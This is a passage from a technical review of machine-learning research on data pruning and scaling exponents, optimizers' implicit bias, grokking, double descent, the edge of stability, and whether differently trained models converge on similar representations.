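
Selection could still improve the exponent for compute if searching takes much less compute than training. At its largest scale, DataComp-LM searched 15.7 trillion tokens to train on 276 billion. Its classifier adds little compute, but a language model with 302 million parameters would need about 9.5 × 10²¹ operations to process that pool, more than four-fifths of the number used in the training run. In the BETR experiments, the classifier selected data at least as well as a language model of that size. Sorscher and colleagues add that one pruned dataset can serve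 many models, which spreads the compute used for pruning across them.

If s = 1/2, scoring compute grows as the square of the number of tokens kept. Training compute grows at the same rate when model size rises in proportion to data, so scoring takes a constant share of the total. With any smaller s, scoring eventually takes more compute than training, even if scoring each token takes very little.

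### Evidence outside toy settings

Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, measured most directly how data quality affects the exponent. They trained translation models on up to 512 million sentence pairs and varied the filtering and the amount of artificial noise. A single exponent, about 1/4 where data was the bottleneck, fitted all these conditions well, and only the coefficient changed. With that exponent, about 46% more data offsets a 10% higher coefficient at any scale. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, describe data quality as changing the effective amount of data, which would leave the exponent alone if the change is a constant factor. Both studies used fixed levels of filtering or noise, so pruning more heavily at larger scales might still improve the exponent.

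Changing the source of the data had a larger effect. When Bansal and colleagues replaced human translations with back-translated ones, in which a model produces one side of each pair, the exponent became significantly worse. This fits Cagnetta and colleagues' view that the statistics of the text determine the data exponent, since machine-written text can have different statistics. *Towards Engineering Scaling Laws with Pretraining Data Composition* (2026) reports that the diversity and relevance of pretraining data also affect exponents in models that analyze particle collisions.

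Data choices have changed exponents outside toy settings, but the clearest improvement from pruning is in image classifiers over a limited range of dataset sizes. For language-model pretraining, the evidence suggests that filtering improves the coefficient rather than the exponent, and that the benefit shrinks as compute grows unless developers relax the filter. Agents that search for data filters in short runs would tend to choose strict ones, and the curves from those runs could overstate the gain at full scale. To show a better exponent, researchers would need to prune more heavily as the pool grows, evaluate on a fixed test set, and show that the compute multiplier keeps rising even after they count the compute used for the search.

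## How the optimizer decides which solution a network learns

Filtering changes what a network learns by changing its training data. The optimizer can also change what the network learns, even on the same data, because many settings of the weights fit the same examples and the optimizer's implicit bias favors some of them over others. Comparing Muon and AdamW by loss does not show which of these solutions each optimizer reaches.

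### An example with two weights

A linear classifier with weights w₁ and w₂ labels a point (x₁, x₂) positive if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is above zero. If its only training example is the point (3, 1), labeled positive, then any weights for which 3w₁ + w₂ is above zero classify that point correctly. Scaling up such weights brings the training loss, log(1 + e^−(3w₁ + w₂)), as close to zero as desired. This doesn't change how the classifier labels any point, because the labels depend only on the direction of the weights.

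Changing w₁ affects the score three times as much as changing w₂, so the gradient is always a multiple of (3, 1). Gradient descent that starts from zero therefore moves the weights in the direction (3, 1). An optimizer that uses only the sign of each gradient component changes both weights equally, which moves them in the direction (1, 1). Adam does the same here because it divides each component by that component's typical recent size, which removes the factor of three.

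Both classifiers label the training example correctly, but they disagree about the new point (1, −2):

| Direction of the weights | Euclidean margin | Max-norm margin | Score on (1, −2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), from gradient descent | 3.16 | 3.33 | 1 (positive) |
| (1, 1), from sign-based steps or Adam | 2.83 | 4.00 | −1 (negative) |

The margin here is the training example's score divided by the size of the weights. The Euclidean norm measures that size as √(w₁² + w₂²), and the max norm measures it as the largest absolute weight. The direction (3, 1) has the largest Euclidean margin, and (1, 1) has the largest max-norm margin. Muon would reach the same direction as gradient descent here, because a weight matrix with a single row has only one singular direction. The training data doesn't indicate which label is right for the new point.

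### Margin theorems for linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for gradient descent. Their theorem covers linear classifiers on separable data, meaning data that some linear classifier can label perfectly. It also requires a loss with an exponential tail, such as the logistic loss above, a small enough learning rate and no explicit penalty on the weights. After t steps the weights are then

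w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the direction with the largest Euclidean margin, and ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the example, ŵ is (0.3, 0.1). With many examples, those with high scores contribute exponentially less to the gradient as the weights grow, so the examples nearest the boundary end up determining the direction. This happens very slowly. The loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t, so halving that error requires squaring the number of steps.

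Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* that Adam instead approaches the largest max-norm margin, and does so faster: the gap to that maximum can shrink as a power of t. Their proof leaves out Adam's stability constant, ε, a tiny number that prevents division by zero. When ε is included, the gradients eventually become much smaller than ε, so Adam's steps become nearly proportional to the gradient. Earlier work showed that the classifier then ends up with the largest Euclidean margin.

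That process ends too late to matter in most runs. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, calculated how long each stage lasts when ε is small. If the learning rate falls as 1/√t, Adam's steps become gradient-like after a number of steps proportional to (log 1/ε)², which is about 340 for the common default of 10⁻⁸. At that point the classifier still nearly maximizes the max-norm margin. Getting close to the largest Euclidean margin takes a number of steps that grows as a power of 1/ε, because the weights are already large and later steps change their direction very slowly. By a rough calculation, Adam's classifier in the two-weight example would need more than 10¹⁸ steps to relabel (1, −2), even with a constant learning rate of 1.

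An optimizer's implicit bias can depend on batch size, sometimes more than on ε. The theorems for Adam assume that every step uses the whole dataset. Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, constructed datasets on which Adam converges to the solution with the largest Euclidean margin if it processes one example at a time. Signum, which takes the sign of an averaged gradient, converges to the solution with the largest max-norm margin at any batch size.

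### Extension to neural networks

*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended these results beyond linear classifiers. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a number c multiplies its output by a fixed power of c. For such networks, Adam tends toward solutions that maximize the max-norm margin. Muon tends toward solutions that maximize the margin under a different norm, the largest singular value of any weight matrix. When Muon trains the matrices and Adam trains the remaining parameters, as in many language models, the relevant norm combines the two.

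These theorems have demanding assumptions:

- The network's output changes smoothly with its weights, which excludes the common ReLU function, whose slope jumps at zero.
- The learning rate decays toward zero, and the analysis treats the steps as infinitely small.
- The direction of the weights settles down, and every training example ends up on the correct side with a positive margin.
- Adam has no stability constant.

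The conclusion is also weaker than in the linear case. The final direction satisfies the first-order conditions for maximizing the margin, but another solution could have a larger margin. Transformers are generally not homogeneous, because their residual connections add terms that scale differently.

Gronich and Vardi tested the theory on two-layer networks that classified 2,048 handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset as odd or even. They trained each network until its loss reached 10⁻⁸ and averaged the results over 10 random seeds. Gradient descent with normalized steps reached the largest Euclidean margin, Adam and Signum the largest max-norm margins, and Muon the largest margin in its own norm. The pattern also held for ReLU networks, which don't meet the theory's smoothness condition, so the effect may depend less on that condition than the proof does.

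### Explanations of generalization that assume gradient descent

Some standard explanations of why large networks do well on new data depend on the optimizer. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) describes one in which gradient descent finds the classifier with the largest Euclidean margin, and known bounds imply that classifiers with large margins generalize well. The bounds apply whatever optimizer produced the classifier, but the theorem that training will produce a large-margin classifier is specific to gradient descent and its close relatives. An explanation for Adam or Muon needs a bound for a different norm.

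Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, point out similar assumptions about the optimizer in explanations of why networks generalize. Larger networks often generalize better, and one explanation is that they have so many solutions that gradient descent finds one near its small starting weights. An optimizer that takes very large steps, or does not search locally, might end up far away. Another explanation is that the noise from small batches keeps SGD out of narrow minima, where a slight change in the weights raises the loss sharply. This explanation depends on SGD's noise in particular, and researchers also dispute whether flatness is well defined or predicts performance on unfamiliar data.

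### SGD, Adam and misleading features

Early evidence favored SGD. *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* (Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues, 2017) constructs a classification problem in which one feature equals the correct label, two are always 1, and each of the others appears in only one training example. Adam gives every feature in the training data a weight of the same size. The two constant features then outweigh the informative one, so the classifier labels every new example positive and is wrong nearly half the time. SGD finds the solution with the smallest Euclidean norm and makes no errors.

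Wilson and colleagues also compared optimizers on image classification, character-level language modeling and two sentence-parsing tasks, running each experiment five times. SGD, with or without momentum, did better on held-out data in every task, even when Adam and similar methods had equal or lower training loss. The datasets were small, and the networks trained on them for many epochs.

Later experiments found cases where the advantage reverses. Networks trained with SGD tend to learn simple features and neglect complex ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. It does harm when the simple feature is spurious, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found that Adam is more resistant to this:

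| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with a colored patch: accuracy after swapping the colors | 66.6% | 86% |
| Dominoes: accuracy on the worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
| Dominoes: worst group after retraining the last layer | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Boolean features: test accuracy | 89.6% | 97.9% |

In the first test, the training images of zeros had a red patch and those of ones and twos had a green patch. The network trained with SGD agreed with a linear classifier on 95.5% of test images, compared with 84% for Adam, which suggests that SGD had learned a simpler rule. In the Dominoes test, each image shows a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always matches the label, while the digit has a 95% correlation with it. Both networks relied heavily on the digit, but retraining the last layer on balanced data showed that Adam's network had learned more about the photographs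 than SGD's had. The Boolean test has a simple feature that is partly reliable and a complex one that is always right.

Vasudeva and colleagues also proved a version of this result for two-layer networks. In their artificial data, one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. Gradient descent learns a straight boundary from one input dimension, while a sign-based simplification of Adam learns a bent boundary from both dimensions, closer to the best possible one. The benefit on ordinary test data was only 0.32 percentage points in the main experiment with finite data. They caution that a preference for simple features can help when new data resemble the training data.

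### Muon and stepwise learning

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) explains how Muon's speed can change what a network learns. In a two-layer linear network, gradient descent learns the singular components of the task one at a time, strongest first, and a component of strength s takes time proportional to 1/s. A simplified version of Muon learns all components at the same rate, so each takes time proportional to √s. If one component is a hundred times weaker than another, gradient descent takes a hundred times as long to learn the weaker one as the stronger one, while simplified Muon takes a tenth as long.

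Whether stepwise learning helps or hurts depends on which feature is stronger. Dragutinović and colleagues lit one pixel in each MNIST image, and its position identified the digit, so a network could use either the handwriting or the pixel. When they moved the pixel to another digit's position, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the handwriting, while the one trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. SGD did better at recognizing digits when the pixel was faint, but Muon did better when it was bright. This may explain why SGD did poorly in Vasudeva's tests, where the simple feature was also the easier one to learn.

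They then tested whether networks discover structure shared between tasks. One network had seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, connected through a common middle layer. It had to compute the same function for every combination of input and output, but was trained on only 14 of the 49. With SGD, the network also gave correct outputs for the other 35, while with simplified Muon it fit the training combinations perfectly but failed on most of the rest.

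In another test, a small transformer learned to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. When trained with SGD, it handled the unseen step of −2 nearly as well as a step of 2. It did poorly with Muon, and failed with Adam and AdamW too. But SGD's advantage disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to the cross-entropy loss that language models use, added layer normalization, or added the feed-forward layers found in ordinary transformers. The experiment shows that an optimizer can determine whether a network finds a shared rule, but it gives little reason to expect SGD to produce better language models.

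### Equal test loss, different predictions

In many of these experiments one optimizer did clearly better, so an ordinary test could reveal the difference. That was rarely possible in *Same Error, Different Function*, where Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained four architectures with three optimizers (SGD, Adam and Muon) to predict how much S&P 500 stock prices would fluctuate the next day. With 13 runs of each combination, 59 of the 66 pairwise differences in average test error were statistically indistinguishable from zero.

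To separate the optimizer's effect from chance, Cortesi and colleagues gave networks of the same architecture identical starting weights and the same data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons across 564,795 held-out observations, networks trained with different optimizers disagreed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much as repeated runs with a single optimizer. Their predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, but the size of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of that typical error. Recurrent networks trained with Adam relied more on recent days, while those trained with Muon relied more on the middle of the price history.

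This is the most direct evidence that networks with equal loss can learn different functions, but it comes from a very noisy task where a simple linear model had the lowest error. Each optimizer also had its own tuned learning rate and weight decay, so some of the disagreement may come from those settings. The one exception among the 12 comparisons was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the pairing most relevant to language models.

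In *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effects of learning rate and Adam's per-parameter rescaling by comparing networks at equal training loss. Differences caused by the learning rate mostly disappeared, but those caused by the strength of rescaling remained visible in how the updates were spread across the network. In an image classifier, stronger rescaling reduced the loss more on most images but could increase it on the hardest ones.

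### Choosing an optimizer for its solutions

Pascanu and colleagues propose that researchers design optimizers to produce such effects deliberately. They argue that developers should judge an optimizer by the properties of its solutions as well as by its speed, and should sometimes accept slower training to get a property they want. One of their examples multiplies each weight's step by a power of that weight's size. Small weights then hardly move, and training ends with many weights near zero, which developers can delete with little effect on performance.

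Pascanu and colleagues' other main example concerns forgetting. They trained small networks on three scrambled versions of MNIST, one after another, using the same starting weights for every optimizer. Networks trained with Shampoo, a matrix optimizer related to Muon, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with SGD or AdamW, and had internal representations that occupied fewer dimensions. They attribute this to Shampoo accounting for interactions between parameters, which should reduce wasted parameter movement.

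That explanation may not generalize. In the test with seven inputs and outputs, simplified Muon produced a hidden layer of higher rank than SGD did, and Shampoo without its running averages takes the same steps as simplified Muon. The effect on dimension therefore seems to depend on the task or on details of the optimizer, and designers cannot yet rely on either result. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to finished methods. They also acknowledge that changing a model's parameterization could achieve the same effects as a new optimizer, though this is harder once a large model exists.

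### Single-pass training of language models

A serious objection to applying these results to large language models is that the margin theorems describe networks that fit their training data perfectly and then keep training. But language models usually see each piece of text only once or a few times, and text is partly random, so their loss never approaches zero. DeepSeek trained on about 80 tokens for every parameter in its main network. According to the objection, that much text determines the solution and leaves the optimizer little influence over it.

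The objection is largely right about the margin theorems, which do not describe pretraining. It is also plausible for predictions on text similar to the training data, where two models with nearly optimal loss must give nearly the same probabilities. But unlimited data does not remove every effect of the optimizer. Vasudeva's theorems average gradients over the whole data distribution, which is equivalent to an infinite training set, and gradient descent and sign-based steps still reach different solutions. A network of limited size can settle on a suboptimal function, and the optimizer influences which one.

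More data of the same kind also cannot settle what a model should do outside its training distribution. The counting transformer was trained on batches of 512 sequences for 40,000 steps, and its training distribution contained only 40 different sequences. It had all the data that distribution could offer, but whether it gave the right answer for a step of −2 still depended on the optimizer. Dragutinović and colleagues note that pretraining text may have similar gaps. Fine-tuning leaves more room for implicit bias because it often repeats a few thousand examples.

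The evidence from language models is indirect. Li, Gai and colleagues found that AdamW models can overtake Muon models after fine-tuning, which suggests that pretraining loss doesn't capture some lasting difference between them. A direct test would train large models on the same text with different optimizers, stop them at equal loss, and check whether their answers on unfamiliar inputs differ more than those from repeated runs with the same optimizer. SGD is hard to include because nobody yet knows how to train large language models with it stably. AdamW and Muon may produce only modestly different solutions, since both lack SGD's stepwise learning and, in the stock-price study, transformers trained with them differed no more than repeated runs did. An optimizer that differs more from both could produce less familiar solutions, even if its loss curve looked ordinary.

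## Training phenomena that depend on weight decay, initialization and learning rate

Weight decay, the scale of the initial weights and the learning rate all shape what a network learns, as does the optimizer's update rule. These three settings determine whether several well-known phenomena appear at all, including grokking, the split between lazy and feature learning, double descent, and the edge of stability. A new training recipe can make any of these phenomena vanish, but the rule that links the phenomenon to the setting may still hold.

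### Grokking

Grokking is a long delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. Researchers at OpenAI described it in 2022 in small networks that learned arithmetic. A common task is addition modulo 97, in which sums wrap around to 0 after 96. The network trains on some of the 9,409 possible sums and is tested on the rest. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), Manir and Rupa describe a typical run in which the network had learned every training example by step 1,000 but did not reach 99% accuracy on the others until step 33,000.

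Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved how such a delay arises in ridge regression, which is linear regression with weight decay. Their model has more weights than training examples, so the examples determine the weights in some directions only. Gradient descent quickly corrects the weights in those directions, and the training error falls close to zero. In the other directions the examples provide no gradient, so the random starting weights remain and spoil predictions on new inputs. Only weight decay removes this leftover part, w. With learning rate η and weight decay λ, after t steps

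w(t) = (1 − ηλ)^t w(0)

If η = 1 and λ = 0.0001, the leftover part takes about 23,000 steps to shrink to a tenth of its starting size. Halving λ doubles that time but hardly affects how long the model takes to fit the training data. The delay therefore grows as 1/λ. It grows only logarithmically with the scale of the starting weights. Small nonlinear networks showed the same pattern in the paper's experiments, though the proof does not cover them.

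The results of Manir and Rupa allow a check of the 1/λ law on arithmetic. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without attention, using SGD, and a one-layer transformer using AdamW. If the law holds, the last column should be constant for each network:

| Network | Weight decay | Mean delay (steps) | Weight decay × delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 0.0001 | 220,000 | 22 |
| MLP | 0.0005 | 45,333 | 23 |
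| MLP | 0.001 | 25,333 | 25 |
| Transformer | 0.1 | 202,667 | 20,267 |
| Transformer | 0.5 | 35,333 | 17,667 |
| Transformer | 1 | 44,000 | 44,000 |
| Transformer | 2 | 65,333 | 130,667 |
| Transformer | 5 | 24,000 | 120,000 |

The MLP follows the law closely over a tenfold range. Doubling its weight decay again, to 0.002, stopped it from learning even the training data. The transformer roughly follows the law up to a weight decay of 0.5, but above that its delay has no clear trend. Each mean comes from only three runs.

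The best weight decay was 5.0 for the transformer and 0.001 for the MLP, a 5,000-fold difference. The two networks had different optimizers, so architecture alone cannot explain this gap. Weight decay also acts through its product with the learning rate. The MLP's learning rate was 30 times higher, so the shrinkage per step differed by a factor of only about 170.

Tuning also changed the comparison between architectures. The transformer's delay was 2.18 times the MLP's in an early test with mismatched settings, 1.11 times with more standard settings (the figure in the abstract), and 1.90 times once each network had its best weight decay. The final tuning helped only the MLP, since the transformer's mean delay over five runs was 50,800 steps at weight decays of both 1 and 5. The 1.90 ratio is imprecise because the transformer's delay had a standard deviation of almost 39,000 steps at a weight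 decay of 5.

An apparent effect of depth may also come from these settings. Four-layer MLPs failed in all five runs at a weight decay of 0.002, but wider ones with a weight decay of 0.0005 and a higher learning rate succeeded in all five.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) measured how often a network generalizes instead of how long it takes. A transformer with 11,856 parameters learned to add two digits modulo 10 from 80 of the 100 possible sums, and a run succeeded if accuracy on the other 20 reached 70%. The success rate was 20% without weight decay, 27% at 0.01, 90% at 0.1 and 0% at 1.0. The paper's table lists ten runs per setting, which cannot produce a rate of 27%, but the figure is plausible because two separate sets of 300 runs at 0.01 had success rates of 25% and 27%. With so few runs, the difference between 20% and 27% means little, but the rise to 90% and the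 fall to 0% are too large to be chance. Test accuracy rose soon after training accuracy in this tiny network, so the study is better evidence about whether generalization happens than about how long it is delayed.

The amount of training data also mattered. On a harder task with four input digits, the network failed in all ten runs when it trained on about 8% of the possible inputs, and succeeded in all five when it trained on 40%. Even changing the number of processor threads, which affects only the order in which the computer adds numbers, changed the outcome for 49 of 300 random seeds, though the overall success rate stayed about the same. A single run is therefore poor evidence that a recipe does or does not produce grokking.

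### Lazy and feature learning

A network can fit its training data through feature learning or lazy learning. In feature learning, training changes the hidden layers until they compute useful new features of the input. In lazy learning, the hidden layers hardly change, and the network acts like a linear model built on its initial random features.

The scale of the starting weights can determine which of the two occurs. For example, suppose a network has two weights in a row, u and v, and outputs uvx minus its own starting output, so that it begins at zero. Both weights start at the same value, and the network must learn to output 1 when x is 1. If the weights start at 10, each only has to grow to about 10.05, a change of 0.5%. If they start at 0.1, each has to grow to about 1.005, roughly ten times its starting value. Both networks end up with the same output, but the hidden feature, ux,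 barely changes in the first and grows about tenfold in the second.

The parameterization, meaning how a network's weights, outputs and learning rates scale with its width, has a similar effect. Suppose a network sums the contributions of m hidden units. If it divides the sum by √m, each contribution has to change by only 1/√m to change the output by 1, which is 0.01 with 10,000 units. If it divides by m, each contribution has to change by 1 at any width. As the network gets wider, the first version therefore becomes lazy while the second keeps learning features, even though both have the same architecture and can represent the same functions. Rules that adjust the learning rate to each layer's shape, like those Qiu and colleagues used for Muon, are meant to keep features changing at a similar rate at every width. Without such rules, researchers using a scaling ladder could be comparing small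 models that learn features with large ones that mostly do not.

Several papers explain grokking as a switch between these regimes, in which a network with large starting weights first fits the data lazily and weight decay later pushes it into feature learning. Xu and colleagues point out that nobody has proved this from start to finish. Grokking also occurs in their ridge regression model, whose features never change, so the switch is not necessary for grokking.

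### Double descent

Test error usually falls as a model gets larger, but it can also rise to a peak and then fall again, a pattern called double descent. The peak occurs near the size at which the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly. Below that size, the model has to average out some of the noise. At the peak, essentially one solution fits every example, including the noise, and it often needs very large weights. Beyond the peak, many solutions fit, and gradient descent starting from small weights finds one with small weights.

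The same peak can appear when the amount of data changes, so that more data makes a model worse. Linear regression with 100 weights gives an example. Suppose the inputs are independent with variance 1, the true signal has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. The standard formulas then give these average test errors, not counting the noise itself:

| Training examples | No penalty | Best penalty on squared weights |
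|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| 90 | 2.60 | 0.43 |
| 110 | 2.78 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 0.25 | 0.18 |

Without a penalty, a model trained on 90 or 110 examples has an error above 1, which is worse than always predicting zero. The best penalty removes the peak because it makes the regression equivalent to averaging over all the true weights that could have produced the data, in proportion to their probability, and more data cannot make that average worse in expectation. Nakkiran and colleagues proved in 2020 that with the best penalty, test error in linear models of this kind falls steadily as either the data or the model grows. They also found that tuned penalties can reduce or remove the peak in neural networks.

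A peak in test error is therefore partly a sign of poor regularization. Weight decay helps here much as it does in grokking, by shrinking parts of the weights that the data do not support. Ordinary language-model pretraining stays far from the peak because a model that sees each text once never fits all of it exactly. The peak matters again when developers run short of text and repeat what they have many times.

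### The edge of stability

The learning rate η limits how sharply the loss can curve around the current weights. On a quadratic loss, gradient descent becomes unstable if the curvature exceeds 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues found in 2021 that when networks are trained with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature of the loss usually rises to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovers there. The loss goes up on some steps but keeps falling over longer periods. They called this the edge of stability. The curvature settles near 200 with a learning rate of 0.01 and near 400 with 0.005, so its value depends more on the recipe than on the task. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports that curvature rises only if the level at which it would stabilize is higher than its starting level and the effective learning rate leaves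 room for it to rise.

Adam has a different limit because it rescales each step. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, derive the limit for Adam with weight decay γ and momentum β₁:

h_max = (2/η − γ)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

Here h_max is the largest curvature after Adam's rescaling. With the common β₁ of 0.9 and a small learning rate, its limit is about 38/η. In the paper's GPT-style models, warmup pushed h_max down. It then stayed near the limit while the learning rate was constant, and rose again as the learning rate decayed.

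Measuring curvature directly takes too much compute for large models. Kalra and colleagues instead search for the smallest learning rate at which the next step would raise the loss, which takes only five or six evaluations of the loss. With this method they found that curvature kept rising during the training of OLMo-2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They also used it to study fine-tuning. Learning rates large enough to move the model out of the low-loss region it had reached in pretraining improved its scores on grade-school mathematics but lowered them on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

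In small-batch training, the curvature varies from batch to batch, so the full-dataset curvature can mislead on its own, as *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) warns. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (Cai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a test for the edge that allows for this variation. At each checkpoint, the test replaces the real loss with a quadratic approximation, corrects it for directions that curve downward, and simulates training at learning rates around the actual one. If a slightly higher learning rate makes the simulation diverge, the model is at the edge.

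The test covered more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 AdamW runs, with models of 43 million to 787 million parameters. The edge was common, but it disappeared when the learning rate became small enough, as it often does late in training, or when the batch size fell below a threshold that differed between datasets. Runs with very high learning rates went past the edge. At a peak rate of 0.04, the estimated limit was about a tenth of the actual learning rate. These runs did not diverge but ended with a higher loss.

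Muon shows only some of the signs of the edge of stability that appear together in the simplest case of gradient descent. In that case, a step leaves the loss unchanged, the next step exactly reverses it, and training is on the verge of instability, all at a curvature of 2/η. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Sublates the Edge of Stability in LLM Pretraining*, trained language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters using Muon without its usual momentum. A version of curvature suited to Muon's steps still settled near 2/η. But steps that left the loss roughly unchanged were far from exact reversals of one another, and the point at which the loss stopped falling depended on how well each batch's step matched the full gradient.

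### Recipes without the setting

The limit on curvature carried over from gradient descent to Adam and Muon once researchers redefined curvature for each optimizer. The law that grokking delay is proportional to 1/λ, where λ is the weight decay, held for both ridge regression and an MLP. Rules like these are safer to carry to a new recipe than the phenomena themselves. Using the 1/λ law, a researcher can expect halving the weight decay to roughly double the delay, at least within the tested range, but could not predict this from knowing only that networks grok.

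The 1/λ law is harder to apply to recipes without weight decay. It implies an infinite delay when weight decay is zero, yet two in ten of Ootani's runs generalized in that setting. The law may still hold in such cases with a different variable. Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2025) proved in *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* that under certain conditions the delay grows as 1/(ηβ), where β is the strength of any penalty that favors a property of the right solution. In one experiment, a linear model had to recover 100 numbers, only five of them nonzero, from 30 measurements. With a small penalty on the numbers' absolute values, the model found them after a long delay. With ordinary weight decay it could not find them, because weight decay favors many small numbers over a few large ones.

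Sometimes there is no penalty to put into the formula. When Notsawo and colleagues added layers to their linear model and started from small weights, gradient descent found the sparse solution without one. The preference for sparse solutions was now an implicit bias, which they had to discover by experiment because no number in the recipe measured it.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) examines why grokking so often fails without weight decay. Like the linear classifiers in the margin theorems, a network that already classifies every training example correctly can keep lowering the loss just by scaling up its weights. The gaps between its scores become so large that rounding makes the loss on many examples exactly zero. In standard 32-bit arithmetic, this happens when the correct answer's score exceeds the others by about 16. The gradient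 for the correct answer then vanishes, and learning stops.

Two changes to the recipe supported this explanation. Replacing softmax with a function that grows more slowly produced grokking without weight decay. Removing the part of each update that only rescales the weights eliminated the delay, and on one task a network reached full test accuracy within 400 steps. Weight decay was therefore one of several ways to prevent the same problem, and the other two could not have been predicted from the formula for its effect.

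A warning sign of grokking based on one training setup can also fail in another. Manir and Rupa found that grokking began in five networks of equal width when the average size of the weights had shrunk to between 0.016 and 0.025. They proposed a threshold that depends on the network's width. But in Notsawo and Prieto's experiments without weight decay, the weights grew while the networks generalized, so anyone waiting for the weights to shrink would have missed the change.

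Some competitive recipes already omit weight decay, including the Muon variant that Hägele and colleagues tested. If Prieto's explanation is right, the variant's fixed weight magnitudes should block some of the harmful scaling, but its learned scaling factors could still let the scores grow. The explanation doesn't predict how fast they would grow in this recipe, so researchers would need to measure it.

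The edge of stability is easier to apply to new training recipes, because nearly every training method takes steps of some size. Even if a learned optimizer has no fixed learning rate, researchers can measure how much they could enlarge its proposed step before the loss rises. This would show how close the recipe's steps are to that limit, but not whether training tends to settle there as it does with older recipes.

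## Whether different recipes produce the same internal representations

The settings in a recipe determine which phenomena appear during training, but trained models could still organize information in similar ways. Each layer of a network turns an input into a list of numbers, which is that layer's representation of the input. Some researchers argue that capable models converge on similar representations because they all learn about the same world, and people sometimes cite this as a reason to expect safety research to transfer between models. The evidence for convergence is fairly good for models that differ in their training data or type of input, but thin for models that differ in their optimizer.

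### Comparing representations

Researchers compare two models by looking at how each represents the same set of inputs relative to one another. They cannot compare individual activations directly, because independently trained networks arrange their features differently. To measure neighbor overlap, they find the k inputs whose representations are most similar to a given input's in each model, then calculate the share that appear in both lists. They average this share over all inputs to get a score between 0 and 1.

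Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares all the similarities at once. For each model, researchers subtract the average representation and build a table K, which holds the dot product of every pair of representations. Then

CKA = ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ / (‖K_A‖ ‖K_B‖)

where ⟨K_A, K_B⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA also ranges from 0 to 1.

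For example, suppose two models each represent six words with a single number:

| Model | dog | wolf | car | truck | apple | pear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 | 10 | 11 |

Every word has the same nearest neighbor in both models, so the neighbor overlap for k = 1 is 1. But the vehicles and the fruit have changed places, so CKA is only 0.25. Two models can therefore have the same nearest neighbors even when their overall arrangement of words differs.

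Neither measure identifies what a representation stands for, an objection that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises on philosophical grounds. For instance, a cow detector and a grass detector could arrange photographs of cows on grass in the same way.

### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained with different objectives, on different data and modalities (kinds of input, such as text and images), are converging to a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things, and images and text correspond to the shadows.

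"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models with different architectures, objectives and training data. Models that did well on a broad set of vision tasks had more similar representations than models that did badly. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, measured by how much the nearest neighbors of an image overlapped with those of its caption.

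However, the overlap reached only 0.16. With 10 neighbors and 1,024 image-caption pairs, chance would give about 0.01, so the similarity is not just chance, but more than eight in ten neighbors differ. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference. More detailed captions raised the overlap, which suggests that some of the gap exists because captions omit much of what is in an image.

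They suggest three causes of convergence:

- **Task pressure.** Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so training on more data and tasks leaves fewer options.
- **Capacity.** If there is a best representation, larger models can get closer to it.
- **Simplicity bias.** Networks prefer simple ways to fit their data, and this preference may be stronger in larger models.

The effects of task pressure and capacity could persist under a different optimizer, as long as it also gets close to the best representation. Simplicity bias depends more directly on the recipe. Huh and colleagues say it could come from weight decay or dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) as well as from implicit bias. SGD and Adam also differ in how strongly they favor simple features.

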